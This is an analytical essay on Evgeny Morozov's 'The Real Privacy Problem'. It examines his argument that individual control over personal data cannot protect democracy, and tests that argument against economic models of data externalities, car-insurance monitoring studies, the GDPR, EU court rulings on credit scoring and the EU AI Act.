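# Evgeny Morozov's "The Real Privacy Problem" and the limits of privacy regulation

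## What does "The Real Privacy Problem" argue?

Evgeny Morozov is a writer on technology and politics, born in Belarus in 1984. His book *The Net Delusion* (2011) disputed the idea that the internet would undermine dictatorships, and *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) attacked the treatment of social problems as faults for software to fix. In October 2013 he published *The Real Privacy Problem* in MIT Technology Review, an essay on how mass data collection affects democracy.

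In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking documents about the agency's bulk collection of communications. Companies and governments were investing in "big data", which means mining very large data sets for patterns and predictions. Governments had also taken up nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any of them. The usual proposals for protecting privacy were stricter laws, better encryption and schemes that pay people for their data. Morozov thinks all three leave governments and companies free to steer citizens with data, and let lawyers, traders and engineers decide a question that citizens should debate in politics.

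Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a bank statement or a phone's location history. Data protection is the body of law on how organisations may collect and use it. This law gives individuals rights, including the right to see what an organisation holds on them, and places duties on organisations. Individual control is the idea that privacy is secure when each person decides who may have which of their data. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) is a classic statement of this idea, defining privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Data protection and individual control are easy to confuse, but Stadler and Herzog's *Data Protection* (1982) had already distinguished privacy, where the individual decides, from data protection, where rules determine who may collect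 what.

### From Baran's computer utility to algorithmic regulation

Morozov begins in 1967 with Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer who helped invent packet switching, the method of splitting messages into small blocks that the internet still uses to carry data. Baran expected a few large computers to sell processing the way power companies sell electricity. Households would use consoles to check whether a shop had a shirt in stock, pay bills, work out taxes and get anniversary reminders. He also expected these utilities to hold sensitive personal and business records, protected from eavesdroppers by little more than trust. He thought it better to anticipate the problem because safeguards are hard to add to a complex system later.

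In *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967), the RAND version of the essay, Baran called for specific regulations: professional licensing standards to help safeguard privacy, free exchange across systems, and an end to the economic advantage of large companies. That advantage came partly from telecommunications rules that let a single company pool the traffic of many users on an expensive circuit but barred separate users from banding together to do the same. A good deal of money was at stake, because communications would account for more than half the total cost of some planned systems, according to Baran's *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968).

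Morozov uses the early date of Baran's predictions to dispute a story told by many digital enthusiasts, in which the networks of the 1980s and 1990s were free until the reaction to the attacks of September 2001 and the rise of Google and Facebook spoiled them. If that story were right, better laws and encryption could restore what users had lost. Morozov calls the feeling of emancipation "probably just a prolonged hallucination". Almost everything Baran foresaw was commerce, and he foresaw the surveillance that would come with it. Capitalism and bureaucracy predate the network, rely on information, and adopted automation easily. Morozov argues that laws, markets and technologies help to sustain both systems, so none of the three will end their demand for data, and he concludes that "something else is needed: politics."

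Morozov moves rather quickly here. Baran himself proposed regulation as the answer to the danger, and Morozov complains that little came of it. The same history would also fit a more ordinary lesson, that early regulation was worth having and nobody enacted it.

Morozov describes a demand for data from both companies and governments. Google and Facebook collect more of it to make their advertisements more effective. Government agencies want much the same data for their own programmes, and can gather it themselves or get it from the companies. These programmes go beyond national security. Tax collectors can compare what people spend with what they declare, and legal scholars were exploring contracts and wills that data mining would fit to a person's character and past behaviour. Cass Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, hoped that data on individuals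 could help with obesity, climate change and drunk driving. A phone could warn its owner against an unhealthy act without the owner needing to know why it was unhealthy.

Morozov sees all of this as following the logic of counter-terrorism, which is to prevent a problem instead of dealing with its consequences. Reforming the NSA would therefore solve little. Even if stronger oversight, stricter access rules and better encryption fully constrained the agency, health, tax and environment departments would still want the data, and for more sympathetic reasons.

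Morozov calls government on this pattern "algorithmic regulation", a term he borrows from the Silicon Valley publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly describes it in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of *Beyond Transparency*. It has four parts: a deep understanding of the outcome the regulator wants, real-time measurement of whether that outcome is occurring, algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive, and periodic checks on whether the algorithms are sound. A car's electronics regulate the fuel mixture this way, and mail systems regulate spam this way. Central banks do something similar with the money supply. O'Reilly imagines speed limits that rise and fall with traffic and weather.

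Morozov argues that such a system takes the politics out of the political process. He says it replaces coalition-building, bargaining and deliberation with data-fed administration, and officials no longer have to explain themselves to citizens they can simply nudge. O'Reilly's own version is more modest. He wants laws to keep specifying "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits", and only the detailed rules beneath them to change the way programmers change code. He acknowledges "huge privacy risks" and the danger that agencies will put data to new uses, as when agencies asked for the NSA's counter-terrorism data to pursue domestic crime, including copyright infringement. He would allow data collection to continue but strictly limit later use. For instance, a system that tracks speed need not store the location of anyone who stays within the speed limit.

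Even so, part of Morozov's objection holds. O'Reilly draws his models from cases where people largely agree about the outcome, such as reducing spam. But people disagree about obesity, including whether eaters or the food industry should change. A regulator who measures success against the "original, clearly-specified goal," a phrase from O'Reilly's chapter in Beyond Transparency, has to assume that this disagreement is already settled.

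### Simitis and the democratic case for privacy

Most of the essay's theory comes from Spiros Simitis, a German legal scholar. In 1985, while he was data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, he gave a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania Law School that its law review published as *Reviewing Privacy In an Information Society* (1987).

Morozov writes that Simitis identified three trends. First, information technology had entered every sphere of social life, and institutions were retrieving data on practically every employee, taxpayer, patient, bank customer, welfare recipient and driver. Privacy was therefore no longer a problem only for a few people caught in awkward situations. Second, new devices such as smart cards and videotex (an early service that put pages of information on a home screen) could "record and reconstruct individual activities in minute detail", and made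 such recording seem normal. Third, institutions could use the records to enforce standards of behaviour, through what Simitis called "long-term strategies of manipulation intended to mold and adjust individual conduct".

Simitis granted that institutions would gain. Insurers could design cheaper programmes, the police could locate suspects, and welfare agencies could find fraud. But he worried that citizens would understand less and less of how institutions reached decisions about them. Interactive systems would give people the impression of taking part while limiting them to stock responses.

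Morozov supports this prediction with the work of Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar who studies data mining. Zarsky described systems that weigh thousands of variables and single out a person for reasons no one can explain in human language. A government that had to justify the choice could say only that the algorithm made it based on earlier cases. Morozov does not deny that such a system could still be good by its own measure. He writes that things might even improve without anyone knowing exactly why.

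Morozov also takes the essay's guiding claim from Simitis, that privacy "is not an end in itself" but a means to a democracy whose citizens do more than supply information to experts. Nicholas Carr, another critic of digital technology, praised the essay but objected to this one point. In *The private and the public*, on his blog Rough Type, Carr wrote that privacy also serves personal ends, since people need it to explore and form a self, and that anyone who justifies the private only by its public benefits shares the outlook Morozov is criticising. Carr seems right, and Simitis's own lecture supports him. In the sentence Morozov quotes, Simitis says that where privacy disappears, people lose both the chance to judge the political process for themselves and the chance "to develop and maintain a particular style of life", which is a personal good. The democratic argument also doesn't require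 privacy to be only a means to democracy. Seubert and Becker, in *The Democratic Impact of Strengthening European Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age* (2020), defend constitutional privacy rights as important for both democracy and the individual.

Morozov values privacy for what it does for democracy, so he can also argue that people may have too much of it. His example is the founding text of American privacy law, an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis sought a "right to be let alone". Simitis read it as the wish of self-made people to enjoy the fruits of their activity on their own terms. Morozov calls the goal laudable and thinks American capitalism owed something to it. But if everyone made full use of a right to withdraw that carried no matching responsibilities, citizens would lack the facts they need to weigh an issue, form an opinion and occasionally remove the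 officials in charge. Morozov cites the French philosopher Marcel Gauchet on the broader worry that democracies which let everyone pursue private interests may use up the public spirit they depend on.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already faced this tension in its 1983 judgment on the *Census Act*. It distinguished data that officials process about named persons from data they collect for statistics. The court accepted that nobody can tie statistics to a narrow purpose in advance, and it required restrictions inside the information system to compensate. So a society can have a good deal of the knowledge Morozov wants for it without exposing individuals, though somebody still has to decide what to count. He would say that this decision is political and must stay open. Simitis called privacy "a tolerated contradiction", and no theory, market or technology can settle the balance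 between privacy and transparency for good.

### The invisible barbed wire

Simitis warned that data processing was becoming "the ideal means to adapt an individual to a predetermined, standardized behavior", that of the model patient, consumer, taxpayer, employee or citizen. Morozov calls the result "invisible barbed wire". He argues that data-driven systems confine people to a space that may be pleasant but that they did not choose and cannot rebuild. People do not notice the confinement because they believe they can go anywhere, and each disclosure makes the wire denser. Morozov blames a combination of capitalism, bureaucracy and risk management that automation has sped up, and expressly does not blame Google, Dick Cheney or the NSA.

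Morozov's image of invisible barbed wire is memorable but hard to test. If people cannot perceive the constraint, their reports of feeling free are not evidence against it, and Morozov offers no measurement that would be. When he writes that "we gradually lose our capacity to reason and debate", he gives no example of a public that has lost it. He does think that people can learn to see the wire and cut through it, and that they would need privacy to do so.

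Morozov also applies the image of the wire to individual control over data. Simitis had said that there could be no progress while people equated privacy protection with "an individual's right to decide when and which data are to be accessible". Morozov agrees, and calls the equation a trap for well-meaning campaigners. A person with complete control over her data might still release them to an insurer, a platform or a public agency in exchange for a discount or a free service. Those are the institutions that build the wire. Her consent changes how they get the data but doesn't limit what they do with it.

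Morozov argues that control over personal data fails if the data eventually go back to those institutions. He thinks they will, because people disclose data out of self-interest, for example to get free services or track their fitness. His argument is therefore much weaker against a rule that forbids an institution to use the data in a certain way even if the person has agreed to it.

### The case against selling one's data

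In 2013, the fashionable alternative to legislation was paying people for their data. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, was its best-known advocate, in his book *Who Owns the Future?* His reasons were largely economic. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he feared a digital economy that enriches a few companies and individuals while the rest of it shrinks, along with jobs and the middle classes. *The disruptive power of free*, in Policy Options (2013), describes his remedy as paying people whenever the data that others gather from them prove valuable. Lanier thought commercial rights would suit the odd little situations of real life better than new civil rights to digital privacy.

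Morozov replies that the idea was not new. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had proposed a property right in personal data in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), together with software to exercise it. A user would state her preferences once, and this "electronic butler" would then negotiate with every website she visited. A site would get her data only if her machine and the site's machine agreed on terms. Lessig had in mind a real technical standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P).

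Lawyers and privacy groups had attacked the scheme at the time. Jessica Litman derided its "fairy-tale picture of easy bargaining", as McGeveran quotes her in the *New York University Law Review*. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Privacy in Cyberspace*, Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered Lessig by defending fair information practices, the standard rules on how organisations must handle data. The Center for Democracy and Technology was friendlier, and called P3P a real opportunity, though no panacea.

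Litman doubted that the bargaining would work, but Morozov supposes that it works well. He even grants that a property right can strengthen privacy. Data fetch a good price only while they are scarce, so owners would rent them out under tight conditions, somewhat as Netflix rents films. A jeweller might bid more to learn a spouse's birthday when the customer is walking past the shop. A government agency might offer a small fee or a tax credit for data that it would later use to nudge the seller. Consumers, entrepreneurs and officials all benefit, and privacy in the sense of control remains intact. Morozov says that democracy still suffers, because companies and governments continue to steer people's behaviour, now under a contract.

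He adds two moral objections. One person's sale of data can harm others who had no part in it, for example by raising what they pay for insurance. And because the butler acts on preferences that the user sets once, the user has no occasion to think about those people before each sale. Decades of campaigning taught some shoppers to read the label and think about who had produced their coffee and T-shirts before buying them. Morozov wants people to hesitate in the same way before selling their data.

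### Simitis and the law

Morozov writes much less about law than about markets in the essay, and his two claims about law differ in strength. Early on he writes that laws will not stop or redirect the demand for data. Near the end he says only that the question of how people can gain more control over their information "cannot be the only question to ask", and that an answer to it may prove worthless if democracy decays in the meantime. The later claim is far easier to defend, and it concerns only privacy laws that leave decisions to the individual.

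The difference matters because Simitis, Morozov's main source for the case against individual control, was himself a data-protection official. Besides his post in Hesse, he had chaired an international committee of data protection experts, according to the February 1987 issue of the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business. The same issue describes a working party on employment that was taking up employees' collective rather than individual rights. The Federal Constitutional Court had also required the German legislature to provide organisational and procedural precautions against violations of the right of personality. Such precautions bind an organisation whether or not the person concerned has made any choice.

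None of this appears in Morozov's essay in MIT Technology Review. Morozov quotes at length what Simitis, then a serving commissioner, thought was wrong with individual control, but reports none of his legal recommendations. The omission makes Simitis seem to oppose legal remedies in general. But the passages quoted from his lecture reject only individual control as the basis of privacy law, and leave open whether a law based on the duties of organisations could do better.

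## Why might control over one's own data not be enough?

In his essay, Morozov argues that algorithmic regulation threatens democracy. He also argues that people cannot protect themselves by controlling their own data, because one person's disclosures affect everyone else. A reader could easily accept one claim without the other. For example, someone who sees nothing undemocratic in a well-designed nudge might still resent paying more for insurance because her neighbours wear fitness trackers.

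### Danaher's version of the democratic argument

The legal philosopher John Danaher restated the democratic claim as a formal argument in a 2014 blog post carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls rule by algorithm "algocracy", and his argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate democratic government requires decision-making procedures that protect freedom and autonomy, and that individuals can take part in and understand.
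2. Reliance on data-mining algorithms undermines freedom and autonomy, and prevents people from taking part in those procedures or understanding them.

He concludes that reliance on such algorithms is a threat to democratic government.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what gives a government the right to impose its decisions. Instrumentalists think good outcomes do. Proceduralists think outcomes are too uncertain or disputed for that, and ask whether the people affected could understand the process and have a say in it. Pluralists want some of both. Instrumentalists can reject premise 1 because, on their view, if an algorithm reduces tax evasion better than officials do, it hardly matters that nobody understands it. Danaher compares this with a problem the philosopher David Estlund raised about experts. If only outcomes count, and some people know better than others how to achieve good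 ones, those people should rule. Most readers find that conclusion unwelcome, although Danaher points out that Plato and John Stuart Mill had some sympathy for it.

Danaher is a pluralist, who thinks that both a decision process and its results matter. A purely instrumental view could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a purely procedural one could justify a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions. But under pluralism, Morozov has to show that the loss of participation and understanding outweighs whatever the algorithms achieve. Danaher thinks Morozov could make a strong case for this, but Morozov doesn't really make it in the essay, beyond saying that people should sometimes accept more risk and inefficiency for the sake of democracy.

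Danaher expected more dispute over premise 2. Enthusiasts who track their own diet, exercise and working habits say that it gives them more control over their lives, so the premise looks false to them. Morozov answers that capitalism and bureaucracy will make the uses imposed from above outweigh the ones people choose for themselves. Danaher thought in 2014 that this was already happening. But Morozov's claim is a prediction about the balance between the two kinds of use, and the same data can serve both. A runner's step count can help her train and also help an insurer set her premium.

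In 2016, Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* changed the argument in a way that avoids this objection. He dropped freedom and autonomy from the premises and kept only participation in public decisions and comprehension of them. A jogger's app makes no public decisions, so it no longer counts against the argument. He also separated the "hiddenness concern", that organisations collect and use data covertly and without consent, from the "opacity concern", that people cannot follow the reasoning of the systems that use the data. Danaher thinks only hiddenness concerns privacy, and he names Morozov among the writers who noticed opacity but discussed it as a privacy problem.

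Individual control over data does not make an opaque system easier to understand. Even if every taxpayer had freely agreed to the use of her records, her consent would not clarify why the tax authority's software picked her for an audit if nobody could explain the choice. But Danaher's distinction also counts against Morozov's own emphasis on privacy. Withholding data may deprive an opaque system of the information it needs, but requiring officials to use systems they can explain would address the opacity more directly.

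Such a rule would be hard to satisfy. Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns goods to any free shelf space and workers cannot find anything without it. The workers know what the system is for but not how it works. He argues that citizens subject to coercion are owed a fuller explanation than that, though not every detail. Trade secrets and official secrecy limit what can be disclosed, even programmers often cannot explain their own machine-learning systems, and new software is usually built on older software written by other people. A human reviewer who can overrule the system may have no basis for doing so.

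Still, the software should be compared with the officials it replaces. Zarsky, whom Morozov cites on opacity, also argued that automation can protect minorities from the unconscious bias of human decision-makers. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build their biases into code, but he takes it seriously and concludes that algorithmic systems may have procedural advantages as well as better results. The democratic claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that opacity is a real drawback which someone has to weigh against the gains in each case.

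### When silence becomes evidence

Morozov briefly uses insurance to argue that individual control over data is not enough. In MIT Technology Review, he predicts that once enough people track themselves, institutions will treat those who refuse as "deviants with something to hide", and their insurance will cost more. Economists call this process unravelling. When some people disclose their data voluntarily, refusing puts everyone else at a disadvantage.

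In a hypothetical example, five people have expected yearly insurance claims of €200, €400, €600, €800 and €1,000. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, €600. Then a device becomes available that lets customers prove their risk.

| Stage | Expected claims of those still in the pool | Shared premium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the device | €200, €400, €600, €800, €1,000 | €600 |
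| The two cheapest prove their risk and leave | €600, €800, €1,000 | €800 |
| The €600 customer leaves | €800, €1,000 | €900 |
| The €800 customer leaves | €1,000 | €1,000 |

Every disclosure was voluntary, and each person had full control over her data. The insurer collects €3,000 at the start and €3,000 at the end, so the device has only moved money from the two riskiest customers to the two safest. The customer in the middle had no reason to disclose at first, and did so only because other people's departure had raised her premium. She ends up paying the same €600 as before, but has lost her privacy.

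The legal scholar Scott Peppet argued in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that privacy lawyers had overlooked how others can ask people who control their data to disclose it. The lawyers worried about companies that compile profiles of people without their knowledge, and proposed to give individuals more control. One of Peppet's students had seen the problem with this in job interviews, where another woman was telling every employer that she didn't want children in the next five years. This put pressure on the other candidates to say something similar.

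The example depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing, that the insurer can verify it, that prices equal expected costs, and that the insurer draws the right conclusion from silence. Peppet reviews cases where the chain of disclosure broke. Before an American law of 1990 required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them and makers of fattier dressings did not. A study of the market suggested that shoppers could not tell very fatty unlabelled dressings from moderately fatty ones. At colleges that made test scores optional, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores, possibly because they shared a view that the test was unfair. Peppet doubts that such limits would help much against insurers, who know exactly what they are looking for.

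### When one person's data describe another

Unravelling depends on what people infer from a refusal to disclose data. Disclosure also affects others more directly, because data about one person are often evidence about people who resemble her. A company that tests a customer's DNA, for example, also learns something about her brother. This effect on people who had no say in the disclosure is called a data externality.

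The economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a model of a platform that buys data from users whose characteristics are correlated. Let vᵢ be the value that user i places on her privacy, on a scale where the same information is worth 1 to the platform. Let Lᵢ be the "leaked information" about her, which is the amount by which all the data the platform holds, hers and other people's, reduce the average squared error of its best estimate of her. If she sells her data at price pᵢ, her payoff is pᵢ − vᵢLᵢ. If she refuses, she still loses vᵢLᵢ, although Lᵢ is then smaller because it comes only from other people's data. The platform has to compensate her just for the difference:

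pᵢ = vᵢ × (Lᵢ if she shares − Lᵢ if she does not)

The more others disclose, the smaller this difference is, and the less she can charge. The payoffs of the platform and all users add up to a total surplus of Σ(1 − vᵢ)Lᵢ, so leaks about anyone whose vᵢ is above 1 do more harm than good.

Suppose two users have perfectly correlated characteristics, each sets v at 3, and the variance of the characteristics and of the noise in the data are both 1. The paper's formulas give an L of 1/2 for both users if one sells and 2/3 if both do. A user who expects the other to sell loses 1.5 if she refuses and 2, before payment, if she sells, so a price of 0.5 is enough to buy her data. Both users sell at that price. Each ends up 1.5 worse off than without a market, while the platform makes a profit of 1/3.

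These two users sell their data cheaply even though they value their privacy at three times what the data is worth to the platform. People's willingness to give data away therefore need not mean that they place little value on privacy, as economists have often assumed. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that closing a data market can sometimes leave society better off. Lanier's proposal to pay people for their data thus faces a more ordinary objection than Morozov's, which is that the payments would be too low even by market standards.

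The market is efficient, however, if no user values her privacy above what the platform gains, or if those who do are uncorrelated with everyone else. The values of v are also assumptions, so the model shows that control can fail badly, but not how often it does. At a price of 0.5, both users could also refuse, since each would demand 1.5 if she expected the other to hold out. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible, the platform gets the one it prefers. Users would do better if they could coordinate, but individual control gives them no way to coordinate.

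### What happened when drivers accepted monitoring

Car insurance offers a real test of Morozov's prediction. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied the American industry's first major monitoring programme, using one insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Those who agreed got an immediate discount, which averaged 4.6% in the main sample. Their driving also affected their later premiums, which fell by about a further 7% for the average monitored driver but rose for some.

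Much of what Jin and Vasserman found favours monitoring. They compared each monitored driver's claims during and after the monitoring period, and used unmonitored customers to remove general trends. Drivers were about 30% safer while the device was in the car. This change in behaviour explained 64% of the difference in risk between those who joined and those who did not, and the rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to join. They estimate that the programme raised the combined surplus of the insurer and its customers by $13.30 a year, or 1.7% of the premium. This modest sum leaves out the benefit to people whom monitored drivers would otherwise have hit, so a disclosure can help outsiders as well as harm them.

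The pool of unmonitored drivers did not unravel. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and the insurer quoted the same base price to those who declined. Jin and Vasserman estimate the average driver's dislike of being monitored at $93, which includes effort and inconvenience as well as lost privacy. Disclosure was therefore far from free, although the simple theory requires it to be. Competition also mattered, because an insurer that penalised refusal would have lost customers to its rivals. Another version of the paper's abstract omits the claim that these frictions prevented unravelling, so the explanation is less certain than the low take-up.

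This is evidence against Morozov's prediction, at least for the years he was writing about, but it is weaker evidence about what came later. Monitoring was estimated to cover less than 4% of the market in 2014, and in the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for their welfare estimates, no other insurer offered it until the second half of 2016. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest American insurers now have such programmes. Some may raise the premiums of drivers who score badly, and a few companies, including Root and Metromile, require every customer to accept monitoring. A driver can still go elsewhere, but her freedom to refuse monitoring then depends on how many insurers continue to sell unmonitored policies, which she doesn't control.

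Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that would make the insurer's monitoring data available to its competitors. Customers were worse off in the simulation, even though they could take a good driving record to another company. The insurer had less reason to pay for data that its rivals could use, so it offered less monitoring.

### Rules that do not depend on consent

Even when other people's choices defeat individual control, the law can still restrict what organisations do. Peppet compares three kinds of rule. A ban on asking for information does little, because applicants with favourable information will volunteer it. A ban on disclosing information works for bank inspections, where a healthy bank could start a run on a weak one by publicising its results, but for individuals it would conflict with freedom of speech. He thinks a ban on using the information is the most promising. In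 the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 barred health insurers from using genetic test results. In the invented example, a ban on pricing by individual risk would keep the premium at €600 whatever customers chose to reveal, provided that those with the lowest risk could not go without insurance.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen gives a broader reason for such rules in *What Privacy Is For*, published in 2013, the same year as Morozov's essay. Like Simitis, she connects privacy with citizenship. She argues that people become who they are among other people, and that privacy gives them "breathing room" to do so without companies and governments making them fixed and predictable. She therefore rejects the picture of a fully formed individual who uses privacy to keep the world out. Without privacy, she argues, a society would lose critical and inventive citizens.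 Because the harm comes from whole systems of surveillance, she wants regulation to make those systems transparent and accountable, in both business and government, and to preserve gaps in them. Cohen shares most of Morozov's diagnosis but sees a much larger role for law.

Salomé Viljoen, also a legal scholar, comes closer to the economists' point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that data law concentrates on the relation between a person and the organisation that collects her data, and neglects the relations that data create among people who share some feature. Companies collect data largely to learn about such groups, so the collection affects many people who never dealt with the company. She concludes that the interests at stake are collective and call for democratic institutions, which neither individual consent nor payment can replace.

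A collective rule also has drawbacks, and monitored driving is a hard case for it. California prohibits the tracking technology, according to *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*, InsuranceNewsNet's summary of a 2023 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*. The article concludes that the lives such technology could save far outweigh the loss of privacy. Jin and Vasserman's 30% figure would only partly support that conclusion, because it describes volunteers, and they warn that other drivers would probably improve less.

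Fairness also matters, and no model can settle what is fair. Many people think a careless driver should pay for her carelessness, but far fewer think someone with an inherited illness should pay for it. Peppet observes that bans on use have mostly succeeded for traits that people cannot change, such as race, sex or genes. In other cases, he expects consumers to fight one another, with the healthy, careful and well-off defending their right to disclose. In the invented example, a ban would cost the two safest customers a total of €600 a year.

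## Do the GDPR and the AI Act escape the objection?

Two European Union laws now contain rules of the kind Peppet and Cohen wanted, which bind organisations regardless of what individuals agree to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs AI systems and takes effect in stages. Morozov's essay predates both, so any claim about how far his objection applies to them is an inference.

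### What the GDPR leaves to the individual

Consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest, meaning an interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. A tax office, for example, doesn't need consent to read tax returns. The GDPR's main tools differ in what happens if the person concerned does nothing.

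| Tool | What it does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Allows a use because she agreed to it | The organisation needs another ground |
| Access | Gives her a copy of her data and an account of their use | She gets only the standard privacy notice |
| Objection | Can stop a use that rests on legitimate interest or a public task | The use continues |
| Purpose limitation | Ties data to the purposes stated at collection | The duty still applies |
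| Impact assessment | Makes the organisation study serious risks in advance | The duty still applies |
| Independent authorities | Can investigate, ban a use, or fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | They can act on their own initiative |

Purpose limitation resembles the kind of ban on use that Peppet favoured, but it lets the organisation choose the purpose, and add another if the person consents. An insurer that openly collects driving data to set premiums can easily comply.

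Even when people consent, a company must collect no more data than its purpose requires and delete the data once that purpose no longer requires them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applies the first duty to AI in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It suggests that companies define in advance what they will collect, filter out certain kinds of data, and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. People often don't know that anyone is scraping their data, so a right they had to exercise themselves would do little to protect them.

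Under the test for legitimate interest in the same guidelines, the interest must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it. The company applies this test to itself, and an authority may or may not check the result later. The duty therefore applies regardless of what individuals choose, but the organisation with the most to gain is the first to interpret it.

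### One credit score before the Court of Justice

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered whether the article covers credit scores. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Such a score predicts a person's behaviour from that of people with similar characteristics, so it is also an example of a data externality. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The applicant complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, an office Simitis had once held, but the commissioner declined to act.

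SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while the agency that understood the calculation would have no duty to do so. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

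The prohibition does not, however, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Someone who needs a loan will usually consent. She then has the right to have a human review the decision, to give her side of the case and to contest the result. If a bank employee actually weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply at all.

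*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what people rejected by an automated decision can learn about it. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might. A credit agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

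Suppose a woman learns that she would have got her loan if she had lived at her address two years longer. She can correct a wrong date or explain that she moved to care for a parent. But she would find it much harder to argue that length of residence should not count against anyone, or that lenders should not use scores at all. A regulator might find the factor irrelevant, and discrimination law might exclude it if it disadvantaged a protected group. Neither remedy gives her a say in how lenders should share out the risk of default.

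Legislators have decided some of this themselves. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to assess whether borrowers can repay, and forbids them to use data from social networks in that assessment. On the day of the *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court also ruled that credit agencies may not keep records of a discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years, although the German register kept them for only six months. Both rules limit what goes into the score of every applicant, including those who never complain.

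### What enforcement has achieved

In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, including about €1.2 billion in 2025. The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures that only 1.3% of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That percentage is a rough measure, since many complaints are minor and an authority can order a change without fining anyone. The total is equally rough, because it depends heavily on a few very large cases, such as the €1.2 billion fine Ireland's authority gave Meta in 2023 for sending data to the United States. That violation has little to do with how Meta steers its users in Europe.

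Changes in what companies do are better evidence. *Data, Privacy Laws, and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider and estimated that the GDPR led the European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing, as if data had become 20% more expensive. Business critics cite the 20% as a cost of regulation, but the reductions also count against Morozov's broader claim that laws will not stop or redirect the demand for data. The study is weaker evidence about the largest platforms, which run their own data centres.

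### Product safety for AI

The AI Act treats AI systems much as EU law treats lifts or toys. The provider must show that a system meets certain requirements before selling it, and authorities then monitor the market. These rules apply regardless of whose data trained the system or whether those people agreed, so the Act relies much less on individual control than the GDPR does.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine uses that are illegal outright, including harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and social scoring. The social-scoring ban covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or character, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. A person's consent does not make such scoring legal. Ordinary credit scoring is legal but counts as high-risk.

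The ban on manipulation comes closest to Morozov's subject, but it covers only manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A phone that nudges its owner away from an unhealthy meal would almost certainly be legal. Morozov's objection to such nudges applies even when they benefit the owner.

A high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, hiring or welfare, must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to describe who could be harmed and what they will do about it. They must then notify the relevant authority, but they do not need its approval.

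Article 86 of the Act gives someone harmed by a decision the right to have the organisation explain what part a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions in which a human had a real part, so the loan applicant has this right even when a bank employee weighs her score. But she gets the explanation only after the decision, and it covers only her own case.

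A product-safety law also needs someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a system that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements.

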